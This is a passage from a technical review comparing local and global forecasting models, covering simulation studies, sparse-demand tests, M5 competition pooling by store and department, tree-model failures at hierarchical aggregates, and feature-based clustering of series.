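These pooled models were all linear and used the same few predictors as the local ones, so the results do not show whether a more flexible global model would have handled the differences between series better.

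### How one global model can tell series apart

In the example, the pool's extra error of 0.056 is for a linear function of one lag. Even with unlimited lags and unlimited data, the extra error would fall only to 0.052, because a linear function multiplies each lag by the same weight in every window. The right forecast is either 0.3 or 0.7 times the latest value, depending on how closely each earlier value followed the one before it.

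A non-linear function can use that information. For instance, it could estimate the coefficient within the window, then multiply the latest value by 0.7 if the estimate is above 0.5 and by 0.3 otherwise. A better version weights the two forecasts by the probability of each type. If the noise is normally distributed, the odds after 10 successive pairs of values typically favour the right type by about 2 to 1 for a 0.3 series and 5 to 1 for a 0.7 series. After 30 pairs, the odds are about 14 to 1 and 110 to 1.

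A non-linear model would also need more than one lag, because with a single lag its only clue to a series' type is that large values are somewhat more likely to come from a 0.7 series. But longer windows leave less data for training. Thirty pairs require 31 lags, which leaves 19 training rows from each series of 50 observations, or 1,900 rows in all. The model has to learn from these rows both how to recognise the types and what to forecast for each.

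Hewamalage and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They generated 100 series from third-order autoregressions, each with its own coefficients, and compared global models with 3 and 10 lags. With the extra lags, the sMAPE of the pooled linear regression stayed at 21.72, while that of a recurrent neural network fell from 21.78 to 20.88 and that of LightGBM from 23.29 to 21.85. Local autoregressions still had the lowest error, at 19.93, so the two flexible models closed only part of the gap.

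When the forecaster already knows each series' type, giving the model that label is a more direct solution. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated sets of 100 series that followed four versions of a chaotic process, and added an input column identifying each series' version. The recurrent network's error fell from 38.27 to 36.68 and LightGBM's from 37.39 to 37.05. The linear regression's error stayed at 38.89, probably because a label on its own can shift a linear forecast up or down but cannot change the weights on the lags.

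### Simulations with known differences

Those experiments belong to a larger study in which Hewamalage and colleagues controlled how the data arose. They used five processes:

- a third-order autoregression;
- a seasonal autoregression, in which each value depends on the one a year earlier;
- the chaotic logistic map, a model of population growth;
- a threshold autoregression, which switches between linear rules when past values cross a limit;
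- the Mackey-Glass equation, a chaotic process that biologists first used to describe white blood cell counts.

For each process they varied the length and number of series, and whether all series shared one set of coefficients or each had its own. The global models were pooled linear regression, LightGBM, a feed-forward neural network and a recurrent one. The local models were autoregressions and, where appropriate, seasonal or threshold versions. They averaged the results over 100 or 1,000 simulated datasets.

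The table shows the lowest sMAPE for each kind of model on sets of 100 longer series, each with 180 to 600 observations. The left and right halves come from different data, so figures can be compared only within the same half of a row.

| Process | Same rule: local | Linear global | Non-linear global | Different rules: local | Linear global | Non-linear global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 21.17 | 21.07 | 21.22 | 19.93 | 21.72 | 20.88 |
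| Seasonal autoregression | 13.18 | 13.19 | 13.22 | 21.20 | 22.02 | 22.15 |
| Logistic map | 52.65 | 52.46 | 46.80 | 27.56 | 27.63 | 27.45 |
| Threshold autoregression | 25.10 | 24.50 | 23.68 | 27.16 | 26.67 | 25.82 |
| Mackey-Glass | 7.99 | 7.77 | 0.45 | 10.87 | 11.95 | 6.76 |

When the series followed different rules, local models beat the linear global model on four of the five processes. They beat every global model only on the two linear processes, where a simple local model had the right form and enough data to estimate it. On the logistic map, the three kinds of model performed almost equally well.

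The rows for non-linear processes somewhat overstate the advantage of global models. None of the local competitors was a tree model or a neural network, so LightGBM's lead may come from its flexibility as much as from the shared data. When the researchers fitted LightGBM to a single long series from the logistic map, with no shared data, it still beat an autoregression, by 48.93 to 52.91.

Local models were much less accurate on short series. An autoregression with 10 lags had an error of 17.55 when fitted to a single series of 1,800 observations. When the same data were split into 100 series of 18 observations, its error rose to 32.92, while the recurrent network's barely changed, from 18.04 to 18.12. When every series had its own coefficients, the 10-lag local model was also less accurate on short series than two global models, the recurrent network and the pooled regression, and overtook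 them only as the series grew longer.

### Sparse demand

Many industrial products sell in occasional batches, with long periods without sales between them. Global models did well on such data in M5, but the organisers suggested that Walmart's aligned and correlated series may have made it easier to learn across products. Mścisz (2026), in *Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series*, tested global models without that advantage, on weekly shipments of 1,200 products from a label manufacturer. The products had no hierarchy or shared seasonal pattern, and on average 91% of weeks had no shipments. He forecast three successive 13-week periods, retraining the models each time.

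In his study, he ran LightGBM both as one global model and as 1,200 local models, a comparison that the simulations lacked. Both versions had the same settings and, apart from a product label, the same inputs. He also ran three local methods designed for sparse demand. Croston's method separately smooths the size of orders and the time between them. TSB replaces the time between orders with the probability of an order, which it updates every week. ADIDA adds up demand over longer periods, forecasts the totals and splits the forecasts back into the original periods.

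| Method | Weekly error, weighted by volume (RMSSE) | Error in 13-week totals (WAPE) | Weekly error, products weighted equally (MASE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of zero | 0.247 | 1.00 | 0.140 |
| Global LightGBM | 0.259 | 0.77 | 0.281 |
| TSB (local) | 0.283 | 1.06 | 0.282 |
| ADIDA (local) | 0.303 | 1.31 | 0.347 |
| Local LightGBM | 0.362 | 1.36 | 0.339 |
| Croston (local) | 0.620 | 7.52 | 13.57 |

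Sharing helped LightGBM, whose main error measure was 29% lower as a global model. The local versions had very little data to learn from. At the first forecast date, a typical product had 82 weeks of history, and with 91% zeros, only about seven of those weeks had any shipments. TSB came much closer to the global model, perhaps because Mścisz had fixed both of its smoothing constants at 0.1, so it had almost nothing to estimate.

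The global model's lead depends on the measure. With products weighted equally, it was almost level with TSB on average and lost to it in two of the three periods. No method beat a forecast of zero on average weekly error. A forecast that puts an order in the wrong week is penalized twice. Total shipments also more than halved between the first and last test periods, so forecasts based on past volumes would tend to be too high. Over 13-week totals, where timing within the period does not matter, the global model recovered part of the demand. That advantage came from the busier products. For products with more than 90% zeros, its error was 1.45, worse than a forecast of zero.

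Mścisz also trained DeepAR, a global recurrent network, without tuning it. The network gave nearly the same forecast for every product, about 53 units a week in the last period, although average weekly demand was 1,428 units. The test therefore supports one global model on one company's data, but it does not show that global models in general are better for sparse series.

In other tests, sharing a model has made forecasts less accurate. Mścisz describes a 2022 comparison by Spiliotis and colleagues on 3,300 daily series from a Greek retailer, in which local boosted trees were the most accurate of 18 models. Every type of machine-learning model except neural networks did better as a local model than as a global one. Only 710 of the series were sparse, so most of the local models had far more non-zero sales to learn from than the label manufacturer's did. Mścisz suggests that sparsity may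 partly explain the opposite results, but the two studies also used different models and data.

*Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) compares global and local models on five sets of sparse series. The global models were better at forecasting the 80%, 90% and 95% quantiles, which matter for safety stock. But local methods had a lower RMSSE than DLinear, a simple linear global model, on three of the five sets. The global models did best on M5 and on a set of car-part sales, where order sizes varied relatively little. On the other sets, only the simpler global models generally had an advantage.

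### What to measure before sharing a model

The loss from estimation error in local models, in units of noise variance, is roughly the number of coefficients divided by the effective length of the series. For sparse products, the number of non-zero observations is a better guide to effective length than the number of weeks. At a ratio of 0.2, pooling can help a lot, while at 0.01 even small differences between series can cancel the gain.

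The forecaster can estimate heterogeneity by fitting a simple local model to each series, measuring how much the coefficients vary, and subtracting the variation due to estimation error. With 50 observations per series and a true coefficient of 0.5 in every one, the local estimates would still have a standard deviation of about 0.12. In the two-coefficient example, the estimates would have a variance of about 0.054, of which 0.014 is estimation error and 0.040 is true variance. Multiplying 0.040 by the average variance of the series, 1.53, gives an estimate of 0.061 for the pool's extra error. This is slightly above the actual value of 0.056 and well above the local models' 0.020. The calculation is less reliable for short series, which are also the ones where pooling is most likely to help.

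Knowing what each series measures can help predict where large differences will occur. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that sharing parameters may have very different effects across identical sensors at different locations than across measurements of different physical quantities. Large differences between series are a reason to avoid a linear global model with few lags, especially when the series are long. They are a weaker reason to avoid a flexible model if longer windows or a type label reduce its error on validation data, since that suggests the model can distinguish the series.

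The most direct way to tell whether sharing hurts is to fit the same type of model locally and globally and compare the two over several validation periods. The forecaster should count how many series improve as well as average the errors, and should check the results separately for long and short histories, busy and sparse products, and ordinary and unusual periods. If the global model is less accurate mainly for one identifiable group, that group is a candidate for its own shared model.

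## Pools taken from a fixed hierarchy

Most companies already sort their products and sites into groups for buying, pricing or accounting, and a forecaster can use these groups as pools without further analysis. The best-known success of this approach came in the M5 competition, where four of the five winning teams trained separate models by store, department or both. Later tests on the same data suggest the choice of pools explains only a small part of their lead.

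### The M5 hierarchy and its score

The 3,049 Walmart products belong to three categories (Foods, Household and Hobbies), which divide into seven departments. The ten stores are in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Makridakis and colleagues crossed the two classifications to get 42,840 series at 12 levels of aggregation, from the 30,490 product-store series up to the chain's total sales. Teams also received prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the dates on which shoppers in each state could use federal food benefits.

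Teams submitted forecasts for the product-store series only, and the organisers added these up to get forecasts for the other levels. The competition's score, the weighted RMSSE (WRMSSE), weights all 12 levels equally and, within each level, gives more weight to series with higher dollar sales. Total sales, a single series, therefore count as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The nine highest levels contain 154 series but make up three-quarters of the score, so a method can do very well in M5 by forecasting the aggregates accurately, even if its forecasts for individual products are ordinary.

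### The winning method

The winner, YeonJun In, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, partitioned the series in three ways: by store (10 pools), by store and category (30), and by store and department (70). He trained two LightGBM models for each pool, one recursive and one direct, for a total of 220 models.

A recursive model forecasts one step ahead, then treats that forecast as an actual value when it forecasts the next step. In the example from the first section, the shared function forecast 117.5 units of product A for week seven, and using that as the input gives 116.9 for week eight. A direct model uses only values already known on the forecast date, so its errors cannot build up from step to step. However, it has to forecast distant days without the most recent lags.

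Each series belongs to one pool in each of the three partitions, and each pool has two models, so the series gets six forecasts. The method takes their simple average. For a product in the larger Hobbies department, one pair of models is trained on all 3,049 series in the store, another on the store's 565 Hobbies series, and the third on the 416 series in that department. In and Jung call the method DRFAM.

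When In tested his models on the last four 28-day windows before the forecast period, the recursive models had a lower average error but a wider spread of errors, so he kept both kinds.

His WRMSSE was 0.520, 22.4% lower than the best benchmark's, an exponential smoothing model fitted to each product-store series. Most of the improvement came from the higher levels of the hierarchy. His error was about 53% lower than the benchmark's for total sales, but only about 3% lower for product-store series, where ten other teams in the top 50 did better.

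The other winners used far fewer models. The second-placed team trained ten store models and adjusted their forecasts to match separate forecasts of aggregate sales, for a score of 0.528. The fourth-placed team also pooled by store but trained a separate model for each of the four weeks ahead, and the fifth-placed team trained seven models, one per department. Both scored 0.536, as did the third-placed team, which averaged 43 neural networks. The score from seven department models was therefore within about 3% of the score from the winner's 220 models. The teams also differed in their inputs, loss functions and later adjustments, so their ranking does not show which partition was best.

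### Separating pooling from averaging

Bojer (2022), in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, recommends ablation tests for this problem, which change one component of a method and keep the rest. For the M5 winner, the obvious test would be to keep the recursive and direct models and the averaging, but train all the models on a single pool.

The nearest published experiment is Ma and Fildes (2021), *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*. They trained one LightGBM model on all 30,490 series with the winner's input columns, in a recursive and a direct version, and tested both on five successive 28-day periods. They also report the fourth-placed team's own scores for these periods, which allow a rough comparison between one pool and ten store pools. The last column gives the scores of a LightGBM model that they trained on the 70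 store-department totals. They split its forecasts among products by each product's share of sales in the previous four weeks. All figures are WRMSSE.

| Test period | One pool, recursive | One pool, direct | Ten store pools, direct | Store-department totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.630 | 0.534 |
| Second | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.656 | 0.631 |
| Third | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.509 |
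| Fourth (M5 validation) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.613 | 0.576 |
| Fifth (M5 test) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.535 | 0.567 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.589 | 0.563 |

In the official test period, the single direct model scored 0.510, which would have won the competition. At the product-store level, the two single-pool versions had errors of 0.867 and 0.872, lower than the winner's 0.884. Ma and Fildes had the advantage of working after the competition, with inputs that had already proved successful, but their results show that a winning score did not require pooling by store or department.

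Over all five periods, the ten store pools had an average error about 3% lower than the single direct model's, and they did better in every period except the last. Some of that gain may come from the team's separate models for each week, which could use more recent sales for the nearer weeks, so the comparison suggests at most a small benefit from store pools. One likely reason is that the winner's inputs included store and department identifiers. A tree can split on these wherever that reduces the error, so a single model can already treat stores differently.

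Averaging had a larger potential benefit because the recursive and direct versions did well at different times. A forecaster who chose the recursive model for its 0.477 in the validation period would have scored 0.660 in the test period. The WRMSSE of an average of two forecasts cannot exceed the average of their scores, so averaging these versions would have scored at most 0.585 in the test period and 0.565 in the validation period. The score could have been much lower if one version forecast too high where the other forecast too low, because their errors would have partly cancelled. The winner's 0.520 is well below 0.585, but it is unclear from these results how much of the difference came from such cancellation, from averaging six models instead of two, or from the pools.

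The large swings in error came from the higher levels. At the product-store level, both versions' errors stayed between 0.81 and 0.88 in all five periods. For total sales, the recursive version's error ranged from 0.213 to 0.589 and the direct version's from 0.188 to 0.565. Ma and Fildes attribute these swings to correlated errors, which training on individual series ignores. Suppose each of the 30,490 forecasts has an error with a standard deviation of one unit. If the errors are unrelated, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of about 175 units. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, that standard deviation is about 3,050 units.

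The model trained on store-department totals had the lowest average score, and its errors for total sales varied less, ranging from 0.220 to 0.410. It was only slightly less accurate at the product-store level, where its average error was 0.855, compared with 0.851 for the direct model and 0.833 for the recursive one. Changing the level of the training data thus improved the average score more than dividing the product-store series into ten pools did.

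### Neural networks trained at nine levels of the hierarchy

Oliveira and Ramos (2023), in *Investigating the Accuracy of Autoregressive Recurrent Networks*, compared fixed pools more systematically. They took nine partitions from the M5 hierarchy, including the one that puts every series in a single pool, and trained a DeepAR network on each pool, 154 in all. For each network, they tried 50 combinations of settings, chose the best on the M5 validation period, and measured errors on the M5 test period.

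| Partition | Pools | Series per pool | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 1 | 30,490 | 0.572 | 0.782 |
| State | 3 | 9,147–12,196 | 0.564 | 0.781 |
| Category | 3 | 5,650–14,370 | 0.566 | 0.781 |
| Department | 7 | 1,490–8,230 | 0.559 | 0.781 |
| State and category | 9 | 1,695–5,748 | 0.553 | 0.781 |
| Store | 10 | 3,049 | 0.560 | 0.782 |
| State and department | 21 | 447–3,292 | 0.551 | 0.781 |
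| Store and category | 30 | 565–1,437 | 0.556 | 0.783 |
| Store and department | 70 | 149–823 | 0.554 | 0.784 |
| Average of all nine forecasts | – | – | 0.558 | 0.776 |

Smaller pools generally had a lower MASE, up to a point. With 21 pools, split by state and department, the error was 3.6% lower than the global model's, but 30 and 70 pools did slightly worse than 21. Oliveira and Ramos interpret this as a trade-off. The series in a smaller pool are more alike, which makes their common patterns easier to learn, but the network has fewer series to learn from.

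The pattern is different for RMSSE. No partition changed it by more than 0.25%, and the two finest made it slightly worse. In a test that ranked the methods on each series, five of the eight partitions did not differ significantly from the global model in RMSSE. Forecasts near the median tend to score better on MASE, so part of the improvement in MASE may come from lower forecasts for products that often sell nothing.

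Averaging all nine forecasts reduced the RMSSE by 0.8%, more than three times the reduction from the best single partition. This supports the view that averaging accounts for much of the M5 winner's success. However, Oliveira and Ramos did not average nine networks trained on the same pool, so the gain may come as much from averaging out the randomness of training as from using different pools.

The choice of partition also mattered much less than the choice between global and local models. Local ARIMA models had a MASE of 0.798 and an RMSSE of 0.934, and local exponential smoothing was about as accurate. Both are simpler than DeepAR, so the gap reflects DeepAR's flexibility as well as sharing.

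Small differences between partitions are hard to interpret for two reasons. Each pool got 50 trials to find good settings, so the global model got 50 in total and the finest partition got 3,500. The chosen settings also look partly accidental. All ten stores have the same 3,049 products, yet the selected networks ranged from 28,003 parameters for one Texas store to 409,683 for a Californian one. Oliveira and Ramos did not include random pools of the same sizes, so their results cannot separate the effect of pooling similar series from the effect of having more models.

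Their results for individual pools show that the trade-off varies between departments. For each of three departments, the table below gives the average error over all the series, first with one pool for the whole department, then with one per state, then with one per store.

| Department | Series | MASE: one pool | By state | By store | RMSSE: one pool | By state | By store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
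| Foods 3 | 8,230 | 0.404 | 0.397 | 0.392 | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.800 |
| Foods 1 | 2,160 | 0.435 | 0.449 | 0.475 | 0.792 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| Hobbies 2 | 1,490 | 0.837 | 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.764 |

Foods 3, the largest department, gained a little from being split. Foods 1 lost accuracy at each step, and its networks may have had too little data. But Hobbies 2 is smaller than Foods 1, with only 149 series per store, and its MASE improved. So the number of series in a pool is not enough to predict whether splitting it will help. A forecaster could keep Foods 1 whole and split Foods 3, but choosing this from the test results would exaggerate the benefit.

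### Pools that combine different levels of aggregation

The pools so far contained series from only one level. A retailer that plans for products, regions and the whole chain may want one model to forecast at every level, which means pooling small series with their totals.

Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024), in *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting*, compared three ways of grouping series in the M5 data. Each product has 14 series, which record its total sales, its sales in each of three states and its sales in each of ten stores. They trained LightGBM on each series separately, on each product's 14 series together, and on all 42,686 series at once. The second option is a fixed partition by product, which the M5 winner did not use. They measured accuracy by mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

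| Training data | Models | Product totals | State series | Store series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each series separately | 42,686 | 1.330 | 0.968 | 0.865 |
| One pool per product | 3,049 | 1.160 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| One pool per product, with store forecasts added up | 3,049 | 0.869 | 0.809 | 0.824 |
| One pool for everything | 1 | 0.773 | 0.806 | 0.907 |

The best pools depended on the level being forecast. The single global model was the best for product totals but the worst for store series, where it was about 5% less accurate than local models. Zhao and Abolghasemi suggest that it was sensitive to relatively large values. This would happen if the training data kept their original scale, because errors on the biggest series would dominate the loss. Pooling by product gave the best store forecasts, even though each pool contained only 14 series. Adding up those store forecasts also predicted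 product totals much better than using the same models to forecast the totals directly.

### Why tree models can fail on the grand total

Zhao and Abolghasemi's models had product totals in their training data. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, trained tree models without totals, using only the monthly sales of each product in each M5 store. They then used the models to forecast Walmart's total sales for the next month from past totals. The forecasts were too low by a factor of up to 496, an error of 99.8%.

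The cause is how a decision tree makes predictions. Each of its final groups, or leaves, predicts an average of the target values that fell into it during training, so the tree cannot predict more than the largest target it has seen. If the best-selling product in the training data peaked at 200 units a month and the whole chain sells 1,000, the forecast for the chain cannot exceed 200 and must be at least 80% too low. In general, if the total is g times the largest training value, the percentage error is at least

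1 − 1/g.

This limit is not exact for LightGBM because boosting adds many trees together, but none of the boosted models that Islam and Mohammed measured predicted more than the largest training target. In the M5 data, total sales are 113 times the largest single series, so the limit implies an error of at least 99.1%. The actual error was higher because each leaf predicts an average, which is usually well below the leaf's largest value.

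The problem starts as soon as the total exceeds the training values. In simulations, the error was 34% when the total was 1.15 times the largest training value and 59% when it was twice as large. On M5, errors under squared-error training were 62% for store-department totals, 97% for store totals and 99.7% for the grand total. Larger trees, longer histories and an input column identifying each series did not solve the problem.

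Three changes helped by bringing the total back within the range of the training targets. The table shows the average percentage error for M5's grand total over a 12-month test, first with actual past sales as inputs for every month, then with the model's forecasts.

| Method | Actual past sales | Own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Divide each series by its own average | 8.2% | 17.9% |
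| Predict the change from the same month a year earlier | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Add the grand total to the training data with a large weight | 14.7% | 33.6% |

The first remedy is the rescaling that Montero-Manso and Hyndman recommended for global models, except that Islam and Mohammed add 1 to each average before dividing. The second was the only one that did not lose accuracy when the model had to rely on its own forecasts. The third was unstable, and its 33.6% varied widely with the random seed used in training.

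Adding every level of the hierarchy to the pool was not enough. It reduced the error from 96% to 14% on a set of 304 Australian tourism series, but only from 99.7% to 69% on M5, where one grand total among 30,490 series has almost no influence on the fit. Islam and Mohammed use the same reasoning to reconcile their findings with Zhao and Abolghasemi's good results for totals. In Zhao and Abolghasemi's data, one series in every 14 was a product total, and the series for each product differed in size by only about a factor of ten.

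The failure occurs only when a tree model forecasts a total directly, without rescaling. The M5 winners avoided it by forecasting product-store series and adding up the results. This method has no built-in ceiling, but the errors can be correlated, as Ma and Fildes found. Even the corrected tree models were only about as accurate for the grand total as repeating last year's figure for the same month. A separate model for the total may therefore be better than a pool that includes every level.

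### When to use fixed pools

An existing hierarchy offers only a few ways to partition the series into pools, so choosing among them carries little risk of over-fitting and adds almost nothing to the capacity penalty described earlier. The wrong partition can still score best if the validation period is short.

Fixed pools are also stable. A product in the Foods 3 department stays there when the company retrains its models, so a sudden change in its forecast cannot come from a move to another pool. With data-driven partitioning, a few unusual weeks might move the product. Planners can also easily understand a pool such as food sold in Texas, whereas a group chosen by an algorithm may have no obvious description.

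A fixed hierarchy also makes it easy to assign new products to a pool. The retailer usually knows a product's department before its first sale, while a clustering algorithm needs some sales history to place it. The model still has no past sales to use as inputs and no average for rescaling. For rescaling, the forecaster could use an average from similar products in the pool until the new one has enough sales of its own.

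The main disadvantage of using a fixed hierarchy is that companies create its labels for purposes other than forecasting. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) describes a retailer that assigns stores to zones according to business strategy, not location, and uses the zones to set prices. The retailer also divides its product categories into finer groups to support its pricing. Pools based on these labels might help a model learn how customers respond to price changes. But two stores in the same zone could have different weather and holidays, and two products in the same group could sell at different times of year.

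Even a sensible label may separate series that behave alike. Sunscreen and garden furniture would probably be in different departments, although both sell mainly in summer. The M5 results do not show how much accuracy is lost this way, because Oliveira and Ramos compared hierarchical partitions only with each other and with a single pool. They also concluded that they could not link the similarity of the series in a pool directly to forecast accuracy, since the pools differed in size and contained different products. Measuring the loss requires a comparison with pools chosen from the data, such as the one Nahrendorf and colleagues made on a carmaker's orders.

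For a retailer with data like Walmart's, one global model with store and department labels as inputs is a reasonable starting point. Separate pools by store or department are worth keeping if they reduce error in several validation periods by enough to justify the extra upkeep. If they do not, a retailer willing to maintain a second model may do better by averaging recursive and direct versions of the global model.

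## Grouping series by their features before training

A fixed hierarchy can separate products that have similar sales patterns, such as sunscreen and garden furniture. Feature-based clustering is meant to bring them together by describing each series with a few numbers and grouping the series whose numbers are close. It has improved forecasts in some tests and worsened them in others, partly because series with similar features can still need different forecasting rules.

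### The standard procedure

The forecaster first computes the same features for every series, using only the training period. Common ones are:

- *strength of trend* and *strength of seasonality*, from 0 to 1;
- *lag-one autocorrelation*, the correlation between each value and the one before it;
- *volatility*, measured by the variance or by how much the variance changes over time;
- *spectral entropy*, which is low for regular series and high for series close to random noise.

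To measure strength, the forecaster splits the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. The strength of the trend is 1 minus the ratio of the remainder's variance to the variance of the trend and remainder added together. If these variances are 2 and 8, the strength is 0.75.

The next step is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average across all series and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a variance that ranges from 1 to 10,000 would outweigh an autocorrelation that ranges from −1 to 1. But standardising also gives every feature the same influence, whether or not it matters for forecasting.

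A clustering algorithm then forms the groups. The usual choice, k-means, starts with k provisional centres and assigns each series to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the series assigned to it and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Finally, the forecaster trains one model on each cluster.

K-means requires the number of clusters to be set in advance. The elbow method runs k-means with increasing numbers of clusters and stops at the point after which distances within clusters fall only slowly. The silhouette score compares each series' average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. These methods measure how compact and separate the clusters are, but they don't measure how well models trained on them forecast.

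In *Cluster-Specific Predictive Modeling*, Fontanesi, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to traffic at a university campus's Wi-Fi access points. They computed 35 features, mostly averages and standard deviations of traffic and user numbers at different times. Many of these features overlap, so the researchers used principal component analysis to replace them with fewer, uncorrelated ones. They then ran k-means, which produced five clusters.

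A separate neural network clearly improved the forecasts for one cluster, but the global network was already adequate for another. Neither worked well for the busiest cluster until the researchers enlarged its separate network from three layers of 50 neurons to five layers of 200, which cut the error by 60%. Both the smaller and larger networks were trained on the same cluster, so the gain came from the network's size. The clusters still helped show where a larger network was worthwhile, because the same change reduced the error by only 10% in two other clusters.

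### Clustering by shape

Shape-based clustering compares the values of the series directly. A week-by-week comparison treats two identical peaks as different if one comes a week later. Dynamic time warping avoids this by matching each value in one series to one or more neighbouring values in the other, while keeping the matches in order.

Suppose one product sells 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 units over six weeks, and another sells 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Comparing them week by week gives a total difference of 4. Time warping matches the first product's two opening zeros to the second's single opening zero, then matches the sales of 1, 2 and 1 in each series. Finally, it matches the first product's last zero to the second's last two, which brings the total difference to 0.

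The algorithm finds the best matching by filling in a table. If D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i values of series x to the first j values of series y, then

D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1).

The last cell gives the distance between the series. For two Walmart series of 1,913 days, the table has about 3.7 million cells, and the 30,490 series form about 465 million pairs. Limiting how far values can shift reduces the computation, but feature-based clustering still needs much less because it processes each series only once.

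Godahewa and colleagues compared the two approaches only on forecasts averaged across partitions into two to seven clusters. For the shape-based clusters, they combined time warping with k-medoids, which resembles k-means but uses an actual series as the centre of each cluster. Shape-based clusters had the better average rank for neural networks and feature-based clusters had the better average rank for linear models, but the differences were often small. On the M3 data, the recurrent network had an sMAPE of 14.14 with shapes and 14.33 with features, while the linear model had 14.04 with shapes and 13.91 with features.

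Whether grouping should ignore timing depends on the model's inputs. A product that peaks in June and one that peaks in August may suit the same model if it forecasts from lagged values. If the model instead uses the month as an input, the two products need different forecasts for the same month.

### Early results with recurrent networks

Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl (2017), in *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks*, were concerned that a global network would lose accuracy when it learned from very different series. They computed 18 features for each series, clustered the series by those features, and trained a separate long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network, on each cluster. Their clustering algorithm, Snob, chooses the number of clusters by looking for the shortest combined description of the clusters and the data. It adds a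 cluster only if this shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the cluster's own description.

Bandara and his co-authors tested the method on two sets of competition data. NN5 contains two years of daily withdrawals from 111 British cash machines, and competitors had to forecast the next 56 days. CIF2016 contains 72 monthly series, 48 of them artificial. Competitors had to forecast 57 of the series 12 months ahead and the other 15 six months ahead, so they also tried grouping by forecast horizon alone. The table gives the average sMAPE.

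| Data and test | One network | Grouped by horizon | Clustered by features |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN5, original test period | 23.4 | – | 21.6 |
| NN5, rolling origin | 23.89 | – | 23.38 |
| CIF2016, original test period | 10.69 | 10.61 | 10.53 |
| CIF2016, rolling origin | 11.10 | 9.80 | 9.95 |

On NN5, clustering reduced the error by about 8% in the original test period, a statistically significant difference, but by only 2% with a rolling origin. Local exponential smoothing was more accurate than the clustered networks in both tests.

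The clustered networks scored 10.53 on CIF2016, lower than any competitor, but their lead over the single network was not statistically significant, and the single network had a lower median sMAPE (6.72 against 7.34). With a rolling origin, nearly all the improvement came from grouping by horizon, and adding feature clusters made the average slightly worse. The gain from grouping by horizon may itself come from using more past data. The grouped networks used 15 months for the 57 series with the longer horizon, while the single network used seven months for every series because some were very short. Bandara and colleagues did not compare their clusters with random groups, so the NN5 gain could come partly from having more models.

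Godahewa and colleagues, whose tests of random groups appeared earlier, made that comparison. They clustered the series using k-means on 15 similar features and chose the number of clusters with the elbow method. The table shows the average sMAPE with one model for all series, with random groups and with feature clusters. As before, the models for M3 and M4 were already separate for each subject area.

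| Dataset | Recurrent: one model | Random | Features | Linear: one model | Random | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 14.82 | 14.78 | 14.49 | 14.36 | 14.41 | 14.29 |
| M4 | 14.21 | 14.79 | 13.90 | 13.77 | 13.77 | 13.30 |
| CIF2016 | 11.47 | 10.91 | 11.14 | 12.86 | 12.86 | 12.24 |
| Household electricity, half-hourly | 34.96 | 36.91 | 35.27 | 39.81 | 39.86 | 39.74 |
| Household electricity, monthly | 26.76 | 25.58 | 27.37 | 24.08 | 24.06 | 24.24 |
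| Wikipedia page views | 46.52 | 46.91 | 47.49 | 131.90 | 131.38 | 90.00 |
| Tourism | 15.99 | 16.50 | 16.32 | 15.86 | 15.85 | 15.34 |
| Hospital | 19.80 | 19.34 | 19.45 | 17.56 | 17.62 | 17.82 |

For the linear model, feature clusters beat both the single model and the random groups on six of the eight datasets. For the recurrent network, they beat each alternative on only four. The simulations described earlier suggest that a recurrent network can partly tell different kinds of series apart on its own, so it gains less from clustering. Clustering helped feed-forward networks on only three datasets, and it raised their error on half-hourly electricity from 38.72 to 45.04.

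### Different clusters for linear and tree models

Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025) argue in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* that the right way to cluster depends on how the forecasting model works. Linear models and neural networks, which they call feature-transforming, calculate a forecast from the inputs and can predict values beyond any in the training data. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which they call target-transforming, average the targets of similar past cases, so their forecasts have the ceiling described in the previous section.

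For feature-transforming models, sharing means compromising on coefficients, so the first algorithm groups series whose coefficients are already close:

1. Fit a local model to each series.
2. Treat its coefficients as the features of that series.
3. Run k-means on them.
4. Train one model on each cluster.

Target-transforming models benefit from a large and varied set of past cases, which clustering reduces. The second algorithm therefore tries to make the remaining cases more relevant by grouping individual rows of the training table:

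1. Train one global model on all rows.
2. Record how important each input column is to that model.
3. Measure the distance between rows i and j as √[Σ θᵣ(xᵢᵣ − xⱼᵣ)²], where θᵣ is the importance of column r.
4. Cluster the rows and train one model on each cluster.

If the latest load has an importance of 0.8 and temperature 0.2, two rows that differ by one standard deviation in load alone are 0.89 apart, compared with 0.45 if they differ by the same amount in temperature alone. The clusters group rows rather than whole series, so one area's summer afternoons and winter nights can end up in different clusters. At forecasting time, the inputs for the next hour can determine which model to use.

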